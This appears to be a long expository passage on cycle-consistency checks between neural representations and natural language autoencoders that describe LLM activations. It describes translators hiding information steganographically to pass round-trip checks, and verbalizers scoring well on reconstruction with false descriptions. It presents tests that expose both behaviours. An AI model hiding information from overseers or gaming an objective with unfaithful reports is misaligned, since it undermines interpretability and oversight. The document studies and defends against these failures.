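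These pathways were also a fairly easy case, because the first one's input included all of the second one's. When the pathways shared no input, training on all the matched clips raised direct accuracy above 99%, but Brito and colleagues didn't try using only a few matched clips in that case.

A matched pair rules out every relabelling that moves that input. In the earlier example, one photograph of a cat is enough to detect the swap. But pairs provide little evidence about relabellings that leave the tested inputs in place. If a wrong matching affects 10% of inputs, ten random pairs have a 65% chance of including at least one affected input, and it takes 29 pairs to reach 95%. It makes sense to choose pairs from the categories that seem easiest to confuse.

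Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, prove that one pair can be enough if the correct F is *sparse*, meaning that each input coordinate affects only a few output coordinates in a suitable pattern. They look for the sparsest invertible F that matches the distributions and translates the known pair correctly. The proof has three steps:

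1. Sparsity leaves only translators that differ from the correct one by reordering the coordinates and transforming each separately.
2. Matching the distributions leaves at most two transformations per coordinate, one increasing and one decreasing. With two coordinates, there are two orders and four combinations of transformations, so at most eight candidates remain.
3. A wrong candidate agrees with the correct translator only on a set of inputs with probability zero, so a randomly chosen pair rules out all the wrong ones.

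In a test that translated digits into digits rotated by 90 degrees, the average error was 0.50 with distribution matching alone, 0.63 with sparsity added and 0.65 with one pair added. Adding both reduced it to 0.20. The harder task of turning outlines into rotated photographs of shoes used ten pairs.

Sparsity is plausible for images, where a pixel usually depends on a small area, but much less plausible for two networks' raw activations. One network's coordinates may be a rotation of the other's, so that each coordinate in one depends on every coordinate in the other. The result might be more useful when activations are described by a few active features, such as those from a sparse autoencoder, if the two networks' features correspond closely.

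### Distances and simple maps

Without pairs, we can require F to preserve the distances between inputs, as vec2vec's pairwise-geometry loss tries to do. If dogs are much closer to wolves than cats are in A, an F that swaps cats and dogs puts the cats next to the wolves in B. This exposes the swap, provided the two networks share those distances.

A cycle consistency check can't detect a relabelling that preserves both the distribution and the distances. In the motion data, for example, mirroring every clip gives the same collection again and preserves the distances between joint positions. A method that used only those distances couldn't distinguish matching each clip to its counterpart from matching it to the counterpart's mirror image.

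Galanti and colleagues propose preferring simple maps because, they suggest, the simplest translator that produces realistic outputs is usually the correct one. They measure simplicity by the number of network layers a translator needs. In their small example, F has to move a line segment from one height to another. Infinitely many maps preserve the even spread of points along the segment, but a network with one hidden layer of two units can represent only two of them. One keeps the points in order and the other reverses them, so preferring simple maps doesn't rule out the mirror image here.

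Their experiments translating men's faces into women's with DiscoGAN, a method similar to CycleGAN, support the idea that extra layers can harm the matching. Going from six layers to eight made the outputs more realistic, reducing their measured difference from real images from 0.203 to 0.091. But the similarity between the original face and its translation also fell, from 0.269 to 0.103. The change of gender was about equally clear with six and eight layers, according to a classifier.

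Galanti and colleagues also searched for relabellings of image collections by training networks to translate a collection into itself while rewarding them for changing the images. They found none. Small networks copied the images anyway, larger ones changed the background color, and the largest produced maps that failed the round trip. Moriakov and colleagues' digit translator found a relabelling without any such reward. This may be because the ten digits are about equally common and easy to exchange as whole groups, but the networks also differed. So a preference for simple maps can work well on one kind of data and fail on another.

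The natural simple choice for a translator between representations is a rotation or another linear map. This restriction excludes most relabellings, but if A's vectors form a round cloud with no internal structure, every rotation of the cloud is a relabelling. Linear methods therefore depend on clusters and other irregularities to find the right rotation.

### Matching several subsets

Another option is to divide both collections by a shared trait and match the distributions within each group, as Shrestha and Fu do with traits such as shoe type or hair color. This requires trait labels for both collections, but no individual matches. A relabelling must then preserve every group's distribution at once, which is harder. If one group has mean 0 and another has mean 4, reflecting values around 0 leaves the first mean unchanged but moves the second to −4.

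Their theorem requires the groups to differ enough that, for any two separate regions of A's space, at least one group falls into them with different probabilities. If each pair of groups fails this requirement with probability at most ρ, the method finds the correct translators with probability at least 1 − ρᵐ, where m is the number of pairs. With four groups there are six pairs, so even ρ = 0.5 gives a probability above 98%. But the formula seems to rely on the pairs failing independently, which is doubtful when the same group belongs to several pairs.

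The method worked well on images. When Shrestha and Fu translated digits into rotated digits, using the digit labels as traits, the perceptual distance to the correct image was 0.11, compared with 0.27 for CycleGAN. For outlines and rotated shoes, the distance fell from 0.65 to 0.29.

A few groups may be too few for representations with hundreds of coordinates. Suppose A's vectors have 768 coordinates and each of four groups forms a round cloud. The four centers span at most three dimensions, so T can rotate the other 765 dimensions freely without changing any group's distribution. Real groups have more structure than this, but four broad labels may still leave some of the matching undetermined. Using more, smaller groups helps, and groups of one input each are matched pairs.

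### Loops through three or more networks

If just one of the maps contains a swap, a loop through a third network C exposes it, but two swaps can cancel, as with the rotations discussed earlier. More generally, a loop misses any errors in the maps that cancel around it.

Let F_AB be the correct map from A to B, and give each network its own rearrangement, S_A, S_B and S_C. Then build the wrong map

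M_AB = S_B ∘ F_AB ∘ S_A⁻¹,

which undoes A's rearrangement, translates correctly and applies B's. Build the maps from B to C and from C to A in the same way. Around the loop, each rearrangement meets its own inverse and cancels, so every vector returns to its starting point. The converse also holds: if all loops and round trips close, we can always write the maps in this form. Closed loops therefore show that the maps agree with one another, but any network's labels may still be wrong relative to the others.

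How reassuring a closed loop is depends on how the errors arise. Suppose the only possible mistake is the cat-and-dog swap, and each of the three maps independently contains it with probability 10%. The loop closes if there are no swaps or exactly two, and 96% of closed loops contain none. If the networks' geometry can't be used to tell which is the cat, each map contains the swap with probability 50%, and only a quarter of closed loops are free of swaps.

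With three networks, a loop that fails to close doesn't show which map is wrong. Four networks have four three-way loops, and each map between two networks belongs to two of those loops. If only the map between networks A and B is wrong, both loops that contain it fail to close and the other two close. The user can then replace that map with the route through C or D.

*Permutation synchronization* does this more systematically. It takes matchings between many pairs of networks, which may contradict each other, and looks for the common ordering that best fits them. Researchers use the same idea when merging models by averaging their weights. Neurons in a layer can change places without affecting the network's output, so corresponding neurons may be in different positions in each model and have to be aligned before averaging.

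*Model Merging* (2026) compares two ways of matching neurons between models. Git Re-Basin matches models in pairs, and a model sent around a loop of its permutations came back with its neurons in a different arrangement, in a different low-loss region of weight space. *C²M³* (2024) matches all the models together without choosing one as the reference, and the model came back exactly as it started. This would happen even with a bad matching, because every permutation in C²M³ passes through a common arrangement, and any errors in the mappings to that arrangement would cancel around the loop. Better evidence for the matching is that the merged models performed better than those from earlier methods.

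Translators that pass through a common space can also succeed at round trips with the wrong matching. *Multi-Domain Translation by Learning Uncoupled Autoencoders* (2019) trains an encoder and a decoder for each kind of data, then translates by combining one encoder with another decoder. Each encoder has to produce codes with a given distribution, and its decoder has to reconstruct the data from them. Relabelling the codes in just one autoencoder, without changing their distribution, still meets both requirements but changes every translation to and from that kind of data.

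A common space still has practical advantages. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* points out that the number of maps grows in proportion to the number of networks, so ten networks need ten maps into the space instead of one for each of 45 pairs. The best space depends on its use. A space built from rotations preserves each network's geometry, which matters when running translated vectors inside another network, while one built to maximize agreement between the networks is better for retrieval.

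Consistency around loops also reduces the number of maps that the user must check against matched pairs. If the maps among ten networks agree around every loop, the user needs to verify only nine of them, provided that those nine connect all the networks. The other 36 must then be correct too.

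## Round trips that succeed through hidden or invented detail

Suppose A distinguishes dogs from wolves, B doesn't, and training rewards accurate round trips. F can then lower the round-trip error by marking every wolf with a tiny change in B's vector, provided G responds to the mark. Researchers call this *steganography*, after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. F can also add a prominent feature that the source lacks, because B's real vectors usually have it. The round trip can succeed in both cases.

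### Aerial photographs and maps

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes the effect in a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. When a new photograph was translated into a map and back, the result was nearly identical to the original. It included a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed that roof as solid gray.

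Boosting the local contrast revealed a fine texture in parts of the translated map that had looked blank. Adding random noise to translated maps changed the returned photographs by close to the maximum amount even when the noise had a standard deviation of 3 of the 256 brightness levels, which is too little to see. Saving the map as a JPEG also ruined the returned photograph. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel did little harm, so most of the information was in the fine texture rather than in the shapes that people read as a map.

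Chu and colleagues also pasted a tree into a photograph at two places and recorded how each tree changed the translated map. When they added both changes to the original map, G returned a photograph with both trees. In another test, they started from an arbitrary map and adjusted it until G produced a photograph of their choice. An invisible adjustment was enough for almost any map, and the adjustment needed became smaller as training went on. Training had therefore taught F to supply faint detail and made G more sensitive to it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case as an example of a system that satisfies its training objective without learning the intended task.

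Hidden detail can also replace content that B could show openly. *Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) translated masks showing the positions of cell nuclei into microscope images and back. In one case the image contained a single visible nucleus, but the returned mask was almost complete. An image with missing nuclei still looks real, so the discriminator penalized F little for leaving them out. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) found signs of hidden detail even when translating between images of two actors performing the same movements, where every image has one natural counterpart.

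### A hidden difference of 0.002

The same thing can happen with vectors. Suppose A gives dogs the value 1 and wolves the value −1 along one direction, while B gives both animals the same vector. F's outputs for the two differ only along one direction of B, where the value is 0.001 for dogs and −0.001 for wolves. G multiplies that value by 1,000 and so recovers the original 1 and −1 exactly.

The translation error is only 0.001, so F(x) is a good substitute for B's own vector. But the perfect round trip does not show that F(x) gives B a usable distinction between dogs and wolves.

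If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate of F(x), the probability that the value stays on the correct side of zero is Φ(0.001/0.01) = Φ(0.1), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 54%, barely better than guessing. G magnifies the noise too, so the returned values scatter around 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 10. If B separated the animals by a distance of 1, the same noise would cause almost no errors.

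### Four tests for hidden detail

Adding noise is a sensible first test because it requires only the two translators and some of A's vectors. The evaluator adds gradually increasing noise to F(x) and records how far the returned vectors move. In the example, they move 1,000 times as far as the noise moved F(x). The noise should stay below the level at which the outputs of classifiers trained on B's own vectors begin to change, since enough noise erases even genuine distinctions.

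A hidden difference can survive this test if it is spread over many coordinates. If dogs and wolves differ by 0.002 in each of 768 coordinates, the total distance between them is 0.002 × √768, or about 0.055. G can still identify 99.7% of the animals under the same noise, although the difference in each coordinate is too small to notice.

The second test rounds the values in F(x) before passing them to G. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 turns both 0.001 and −0.001 into 0, which removes the difference between them. But it turns 0.006 and 0.004 into 0.01 and 0, which makes the difference five times larger. The evaluator should therefore repeat the test with the rounding grid shifted by random amounts. With a step of 0.01, a randomly shifted grid separates two values that differ by 0.002 only a fifth of the time.

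A coarser kind of rounding replaces F(x) with its nearest neighbor among B's real vectors. This removes any detail that no real vector has, but it also removes genuine detail if there are few real vectors to choose from. Replacing held-out vectors from B in the same way measures how much error the replacement alone causes.

Next, the evaluator projects F(x) onto the directions along which B's real vectors vary most, such as the principal components that account for 99% of their variance. If B's vectors hardly vary along the direction with the hidden difference, the projection removes it, even when it is spread over hundreds of coordinates. The discarded 1% may contain information that B needs, so the evaluator should check that classifiers trained on B's vectors still work after the projection. The projection also misses a difference hidden in the last decimal places along a direction where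 B's vectors vary a lot, and rounding is more useful in that case.

The last test is to fit a new G on matched pairs. If the original G recovers the animal and the new one can't, F and the original G share a code that isn't part of B's representation.

Without matched pairs, the evaluator can still compare the original G's results on F's outputs with its results on real vectors from B. Li, Tang and colleagues (2019) made this kind of comparison in *Asymmetric GAN for Unpaired Image-to-image Translation*, using street photographs and label maps, in which each color stands for a kind of object. CycleGAN restored photographs almost perfectly from label maps it had generated, but did much worse with real label maps, even when the generated and real maps looked similar.

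Almahairi and colleagues noticed a related sign in a version of CycleGAN with an extra random input, which they trained on shoes and outlines of shoes. Given a real outline, the model produced a different shoe for each of five random inputs, but given an outline it had made from a photograph, it produced the same shoe all five times. That outline evidently contained the details of the shoe, so changing the random input had no effect.

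### Measurements on street scenes

Bashkirova and colleagues turned the noise and rounding tests into scores. They translated frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V into label maps and back. For their *reconstruction honesty* score, they replaced each pixel of the translated map with the nearest color that real label maps use:

RH = average of ‖G(round(F(x))) − x‖ − ‖G(F(x)) − x‖.

This is the extra round-trip error caused by rounding, so lower is better. The published formula subtracts the matched target instead of x, which seems to be a slip. The noise score is the mean squared change in the returned frame, summed over noise levels from 0 to 0.2.

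They also tried two defenses during training. One added noise to the translated map before G received it. The other added a discriminator that received the original and returned frames in random order and identified which was the fake.

| Method | Overlap of translated map with true map | Extra error from rounding | Noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.157 | 27.4 | 447 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 0.167 | 9.2 | 94 |
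| CycleGAN with the extra discriminator | 0.169 | 11.4 | 213 |
| UNIT | 0.044 | 6.4 | 362 |
| MUNIT with a round-trip loss | 0.084 | 2.5 | 245 |
| Trained on matched pairs | 0.337 | – | – |

Training with noise cut the extra error from rounding by two thirds but improved the translated maps only slightly. UNIT and MUNIT, two other methods for unpaired images, had the lowest rounding scores and the worst translations. Their scores may have been low because their returned frames were already poor, so rounding could do less damage. A good score on this test is therefore not evidence that the translation is correct, and it needs to be reported with the ordinary round-trip error.

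The two scores can also fall by different proportions. On aerial photographs and maps, training with noise reduced the rounding score from 21.8 to 12.3 but the noise score only from 251 to 222.

Bashkirova and colleagues tested the opposite direction, from label maps to frames, with an independent translator that they had trained only on real matched pairs. It converted the generated frames and the corresponding real frames into label maps. The overlap between the two sets of maps was 0.203 for CycleGAN and 0.230 for the version trained with noise. This test is the image equivalent of fitting a new return translator, and the improvement was again modest.

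### The cost of preventing hidden detail

Defenses during training have to remove the hidden detail without destroying the training signal. Bashkirova and colleagues chose the lowest noise level at which returned frames lost the fine texture that a label map can't contain. They also used lower weights on the round-trip loss with the noise defense, so noise may not explain the whole improvement, although lower weights alone made ordinary CycleGAN unreliable. With the extra discriminator, the model still passed some road markings through in hidden form.

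In *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022) worked with labelled street photographs. Before translating a label map back into a photograph, they added Gaussian noise, rounded the class scores to a fixed number of levels, or kept only the highest score for each pixel. Their best result was 5.7 percentage points better than the same system without noise and 4.9 points better than a network trained with no round trip, so the round trip without noise had made the label maps 0.8 points worse.

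Noise can also make training unstable. Utz and colleagues used their generated images and returned masks to train a network that finds nuclei, and tested it on real images. The F1 score, which combines missed nuclei and false detections, was 68.6% with ordinary CycleGAN. With noise it averaged 50.3%, with a standard deviation of 37 points over three runs. A filter that removed the finest half of the image's frequency components raised the score to 74.0%, and a separate denoising network reached 74.7%. When detected nuclei had to match the true outlines more closely, the filter scored 67.4%, compared with 62.4% for the denoising network and 43.3% for ordinary CycleGAN.

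The filter is a form of projection, and it seemed to remove the hidden detail completely. F still failed to draw some of the nuclei in the original mask, but the returned mask now lacked those nuclei too, so the round trip revealed the loss.

A translator trained with one of these defenses needs to be checked with a different test. If training added noise of 0.01, F could have learned to separate dogs and wolves by 0.1 in a direction that B doesn't use, and the translator would still pass the same noise test almost every time.

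### Features added to match the target

F can also add or remove large features because the two training collections contain them in different proportions. If a share p of A's inputs and a share q of B's have some feature, F must change that feature in at least |p − q| of A's inputs to match B's distribution exactly. For example, if 50% of the source scans and 80% of the target scans show a tumor, F has to add a tumor to at least 60% of the healthy source scans.

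Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed this with two types of brain MRI image. Half of their source images showed tumors, while the share in the target collection ranged from 0% to 100% in 11 steps. As the target share rose, a separate classifier found tumors in more of CycleGAN's translations. CycleGAN removed tumors from sick patients' scans when no target images showed them, and added tumors to healthy patients' scans when all target images did. The classifier was right on only 80% of test images, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the example images show the same pattern.

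A method trained on matched pairs to minimize the error in each pixel was the least affected. It failed mainly when its training data contained no tumors and the test images did. Cohen and colleagues advised against using translated images for diagnosis without a way to verify them, but did not object to using them as extra training data for other models.

Their experiment did not measure round-trip errors, but they point out that the translated image can encode whatever G needs to restore the original. F could remove a tumor but leave a faint trace that G uses to restore it. An added tumor is even easier to miss, because G only has to remove it.

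A simple test for two networks is to train one classifier for the feature on A's vectors and another on B's, then compare their predictions for x and F(x). This requires labels on each side but no matched pairs. If the first classifier detects wolves in 10% of inputs and the second detects them in 40% of the translations, F has probably added wolves. Comparing the predictions input by input also reveals additions and removals that cancel out in the totals.

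*Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025) still names distribution matching as a cause of false and missing features. *Bridging Day and Night* (2026) addresses translators that add things such as misplaced lights when they turn daytime street scenes into night scenes. It trains the translator with one penalty that detects these additions and another that suppresses them. For traffic lights, a detector trained on the translated images beat the lower bound only when both penalties were used.

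A round trip can miss an invented detail even when the return map is known exactly. *HalluGen* (2025) adds false details to restored medical images to create test cases for detectors. The altered images look realistic, and many of the false details hardly change what a scanner would have measured. Using the known return map to convert such an image back into a measurement therefore gives a low error against the original measurement, even though the anatomy is wrong.

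*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) approaches the limit from the other side. It pastes details such as blood vessels or a cyst into a brain scan in such a way that the measurement barely changes. A reconstruction network then produces nearly the same image with or without the detail, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. The same applies to a translator. If A gives two inputs the same vector x and B gives them different vectors y₁ and y₂, then

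‖F(x) − y₁‖ + ‖F(x) − y₂‖ ≥ ‖y₁ − y₂‖,

and at least one of the two errors is half the distance between y₁ and y₂ or more.

Finding such errors requires outside information. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) compares a restored scan with a reference scan patch by patch. In one CT scan, it flagged a plaque-like spot that a network had added, an area of fat that appeared as air, and one apparent false alarm. For translations between two networks, the equivalent of the reference scan is a matched pair of representations, one from each network for the same input.

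### An extra input for the missing detail

The most principled remedy is the separate channel for surplus detail mentioned earlier. In the Augmented CycleGAN of Almahairi and colleagues, a round trip from A has four steps:

1. Draw a random code z and compute a translation ỹ = F(x, z). The code decides details that B represents and A doesn't, such as coat color.
2. Compute a second code w from x and ỹ. It holds what x contains and ỹ lacks.
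3. Return to A with G(ỹ, w) and penalize any difference from x.
4. Try to recover z from x and ỹ, and penalize any error, so that F can't ignore z.

Discriminators push the translations to look like B's real vectors and w to look like a random draw.

Giving each translator a random input isn't enough to make its outputs vary. G has to return the same x whatever random input it receives, so it minimizes error by ignoring that input. When Almahairi and colleagues translated male faces into female ones, this simpler version scored 0.008 on a measure of output variety, compared with 0.108 for Augmented CycleGAN. In the shoe experiment, adding noise to the outlines also degraded the returned photographs less with Augmented CycleGAN, which suggests that it hid less information in the outlines.

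Li and colleagues used an extra code only on the richer side. When translating street photographs into label maps, their method labelled 74.9% of pixels correctly, compared with 58.4% for CycleGAN and 52.3% for Augmented CycleGAN. Training could fail on small collections or when one side was much richer than the other. Adding penalties to stabilize it improved the photographs generated from label maps but reduced the share of correctly labelled pixels from 74.9% to 63.1%.

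When G also receives a code w, an accurate round trip may depend more on w than on F(x). Making w look like a random draw doesn't prevent this, because random-looking numbers can carry as much information. To check for this, the evaluator can leave the code blank or give G the translation of one input and the code of another. If both networks distinguish cats from dogs, a cat's translation with a dog's code should come back as a cat, and getting a dog instead means the code carried the distinction.

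The random code z doesn't supply any missing facts either. A coat color drawn at random is still invented, but translating the same x with several values of z shows which details are guesses. Supplying real information is better than drawing z at random, when that information exists. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) describes a system that translates MRI scans into PET scans and also receives patients' cognitive scores and Alzheimer's biomarkers. It preserved signs of disease better than the same system without the scores and biomarkers.

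### Checking only one direction

If only A makes extra distinctions, the evaluator can drop the A-to-B-to-A trip, as Gadermayr and colleagues did when training on their muscle scans. But the remaining B-to-A-to-B trip can still succeed through hidden detail. The trip with the single visible nucleus started from a mask, which contains less information than a microscope image, and still returned almost the whole mask. So the noise and rounding tests are just as necessary for a one-sided check.

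Benaim and Wolf (2017), in *One-Sided Unsupervised Domain Mapping*, trained F without G, requiring F to preserve the distances between pairs of inputs after adjusting for the average and spread of distances in each collection. They argue that an exact round trip is unreasonable for zebras and horses, since a zebra translated into a horse loses its stripes.

Correct translations also preserve distances only approximately. Benaim and Wolf compared the distances between real street photographs with the distances between their correct label maps, and found a correlation of only 0.65. If A separates dogs from wolves and B doesn't, the distance penalty pushes F to keep them apart in B. A faint mark wouldn't separate them enough, so F may add a large difference that B's own vectors don't have.

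*TraVeLGAN* (Amodio and Krishnaswamy, 2019) compares images in a space learned by a third network, where F has to preserve both the length and the direction of the difference between two images. The method was designed for collections with little in common, such as abacuses and crosswords. When CycleGAN translated abacuses into crosswords, its round-trip loss led it to turn every black bead into a white square, which was easy to reverse but didn't look like a crossword. For sketches and photographs of shoes, where a close match is possible, CycleGAN was more accurate, with a squared error of 0.148 on the photographs compared with 0.267 for TraVeLGAN. Because the third network is trained together with F, the two could in principle learn to share a hidden code, so this method also needs a noise test.

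When each network makes distinctions that the other lacks, the evaluator can limit the check to distinctions that classifiers can detect in both networks' own vectors. If the round trip accurately returns any other distinction, that is a reason to look for hidden detail.

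## Round trips through written descriptions

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) translates an activation into English and back, whereas most cycle consistency checks translate into a list of numbers that people can't read. One language model describes the activation in a few short paragraphs, and a second rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Researchers can compare the description with the text that produced the activation and measure how often an accurate reconstruction comes with a true description.

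Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a similar method, Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, at about the same time. The two methods differ mainly in the examples that the describing model learns from before round-trip training begins.

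Here network A is the language model under study, and English takes the place of network B. The *verbalizer* is the forward translator F, and the *reconstructor* is the return translator G. We can't measure the translation error because nobody knows the correct English description of an activation, so training uses only the A-to-B-to-A trip.

### How the two models learn

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where the vector for a token (a word or part of a word) would normally go. The reconstructor processes the description with its layers up to the one the activation came from, then applies an affine map to its own activation at the last token.

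Untrained copies fail. A model has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and it responds with nonsense. Training therefore begins with a *warm start*:

1. Cut texts off at random points and record the activation at each last token.
2. Give Claude Opus 4.5 each text up to that point and ask which features a language model would use to predict what comes next.
3. Train the verbalizer to produce Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from Claude's answer.

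Claude never receives the activation, so its answers are guesses, based on the text, about what another model might represent, even though the results look like matched pairs. At the end of this stage, the round trip typically explains 30 to 40% of the variance.

Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation h, and each description z receives the reward −‖h − G(z)‖². Training increases the probability of descriptions with higher rewards than others in their group. Meanwhile, ordinary regression brings G(z) closer to h. The method scales all activations to length 1 beforehand, so the descriptions don't have to convey an activation's length.

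This reward would be just as high for gibberish that G could decode. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers did produce garbled text while the fraction of variance explained went up. Besides the warm start, the method therefore uses a penalty, called a Kullback–Leibler penalty, on drifting away from the warm-started verbalizer. Leaving out some refinements, training maximizes the average of

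−‖h − G(z)‖² − β log(p(z | h) / p₀(z | h)),

where p and p₀ are the probabilities that the current and the warm-started verbalizer give to the description z, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The warm-started verbalizer would almost never write gibberish, so p₀ is tiny and the penalty is large. A fluent false sentence can have a fairly high p₀, however, and then costs little. The penalty keeps the text readable without making it true.

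The finished NLAs for three Claude models explained 60 to 80% of the variance. That is a lot for a description of under 500 tokens, but a description that copied the source text would also score well. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on only the last 12 tokens of each source text, and it explained 64% of the variance. Their standard NLA didn't mainly copy, since its descriptions shared an average of only 2.8 consecutive tokens with the source. A variant that received 12 neighboring activations at once shared an average of 11.2 and explained about 80% of the variance. A reported score of 0.7 is therefore hard to interpret without a copying baseline for the same model and layer.

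### Starting from false descriptions

If an accurate round trip required true descriptions, training would correct a verbalizer that started out with false ones. One experiment tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. For the warm start, the researchers asked Claude to write false statements about each text. They kept the rest of the method the same and compared the result with a normally trained control.

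| | Control | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Fraction of variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means that Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claim true of the source text, with partial credit for claims that were partly true. At the end of training, 99.3% of the claims from the false start were implausible, but its round trips were almost as good as the control's. The control's claims also became much less accurate as its round trips improved.

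The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that a few true details carry most of the information. Even when Claude invented everything else, it usually quoted the end of the text correctly. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, it wrongly traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages but correctly gave the last word as "wheat". An NLA warm-started on only the final paragraph of each description, the one about the last token, still explained 67% of the variance.

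The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern that G can learn. If the verbalizer regularly describes baking recipes as texts about dogs, G can learn to rebuild a recipe's activation from a mention of dogs. This would be a relabelling, like the swap of cats and dogs, except that anyone can read the wrong label. The result for the final paragraph favors the first explanation, but both could be true. To tell them apart, an evaluator could exchange the false paragraphs between texts but leave each final paragraph in place. If the round trips got much worse, the false paragraphs had been carrying information.

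Training did remove some nonsense. In another run, the researchers ended every warm-start description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer dropped the sentence within 100 of about 780 training steps. A sentence that is the same for every text can't help G tell activations apart, and it takes up space in a description limited to 150 tokens. A false claim that varies with the text can help G, so training doesn't discourage it in the same way.

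These runs used one small model and only 20,000 documents. Among claims from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, 64% of those about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those that named someone or something and 24% of those that gave other details. Its round trips explained 61% of the variance, less than those of either small NLA. The judging methods differed, but the comparison does not support ranking NLAs by their reconstruction scores.

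### More information and more unsupported claims

Descriptions can become more informative and less truthful at the same time. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three open models and measured the two properties separately. One language-model judge answered questions about the source text using only the description. Another judge checked each claim in the description against the source text.

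Using only the descriptions, the first judge correctly answered 78 to 84% of questions about topic, grammar and similar properties, and picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But the second judge found that the source contradicted or failed to support 78 to 84% of the claims.

A harder test used pairs of texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Lek and colleagues compared the probability the judge assigned to the right answer when it had the right description with the probability it assigned when it had the description of the other text. After the warm start, the average log ratio of the two was between 0.6 and 1.1, which means the right description made the correct answer about two to three times as likely as the wrong one did. After a few hundred training steps, the descriptions had come to carry information specific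 to each text, and the average log ratio had risen to between 1.2 and 2.4, a factor of about three to eleven.

Over the same runs, an index of unsupported claims and writing faults rose with the fraction of variance explained (correlations between 0.78 and 0.96). Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate, so this doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes more false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a high but roughly constant rate of false claims in their NLAs. The two teams used different models and judges, which may explain the difference, but neither saw false claims become rarer as the round trips improved.

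An example from Lek and colleagues suggests how a false claim can be informative. The source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description contained three other names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Both are wrong, but they end much like the real surname, which may help G rebuild an activation that represents part of the name. A reader who took the description literally would learn only that the text is probably about someone's real name.

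### Information that the error can't reward

The reconstruction reward can also ignore true and useful information. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). If it points right, the description "horizontal" is true and rules out up and down.

Given the description "horizontal", G still has to return a single vector of length 1. If that vector always points right, the squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, an average of 2. If it points up, the error is 2 in both cases. No other guess has a lower average. Without any description, a vector pointing right gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 across the four possible directions, which also average 2. "Horizontal" therefore halves the number of possibilities without lowering the average error, so the verbalizer gets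 no credit for it.

A description like "right or up" also leaves two possibilities, but G does much better with it because it can guess the direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), which has a squared error of 0.59 in both cases. In general, the lowest average error is 2 − 2‖m‖, where m is the mean of the activations that fit the description. The reward therefore depends only on the length of m, which is zero for "horizontal" because right and left cancel out.

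Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives G a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has it remove the noise. In the example, let the noisy copy be x = 0.71h + 0.71ε, where ε is standard normal noise in each coordinate, and suppose x is (0.6, 0.6), which is equally close to right and up. Without a description, the best estimate of h is about (0.35, 0.35), with a squared error of 0.55. The description "horizontal" rules out up, so the best estimate becomes (0.69, 0) and the error falls to 0.10. Flow-NLA combines the errors at many noise levels into one reward, so writing "horizontal" now increases the verbalizer's reward.

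Lek and colleagues compared the two rewards on all three models:

| Model | Reward | Correct answers about the source | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing faults per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
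| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The descriptions were about as informative as before and contained fewer false claims. On a separate test of whether the model under study would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, Flow-NLA did better for Gemma but worse for the other two models.

The four-direction example doesn't explain why false claims became rarer, since the new reward still favors any wording that helps G, true or false. Lek and colleagues also caution that other differences between the runs may have contributed. Even with Flow-NLA, well over half the claims had no support in the source.

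### What the descriptions get right

The descriptions can still be informative despite their high rates of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a reader could recover known facts from them, and accuracy improved during training for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as the NLA for Opus 4.6 going from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions. A model with the original text would also do well on these tests, so they measure how much of the text's information reaches the description, not whether an NLA is the best way to get it.

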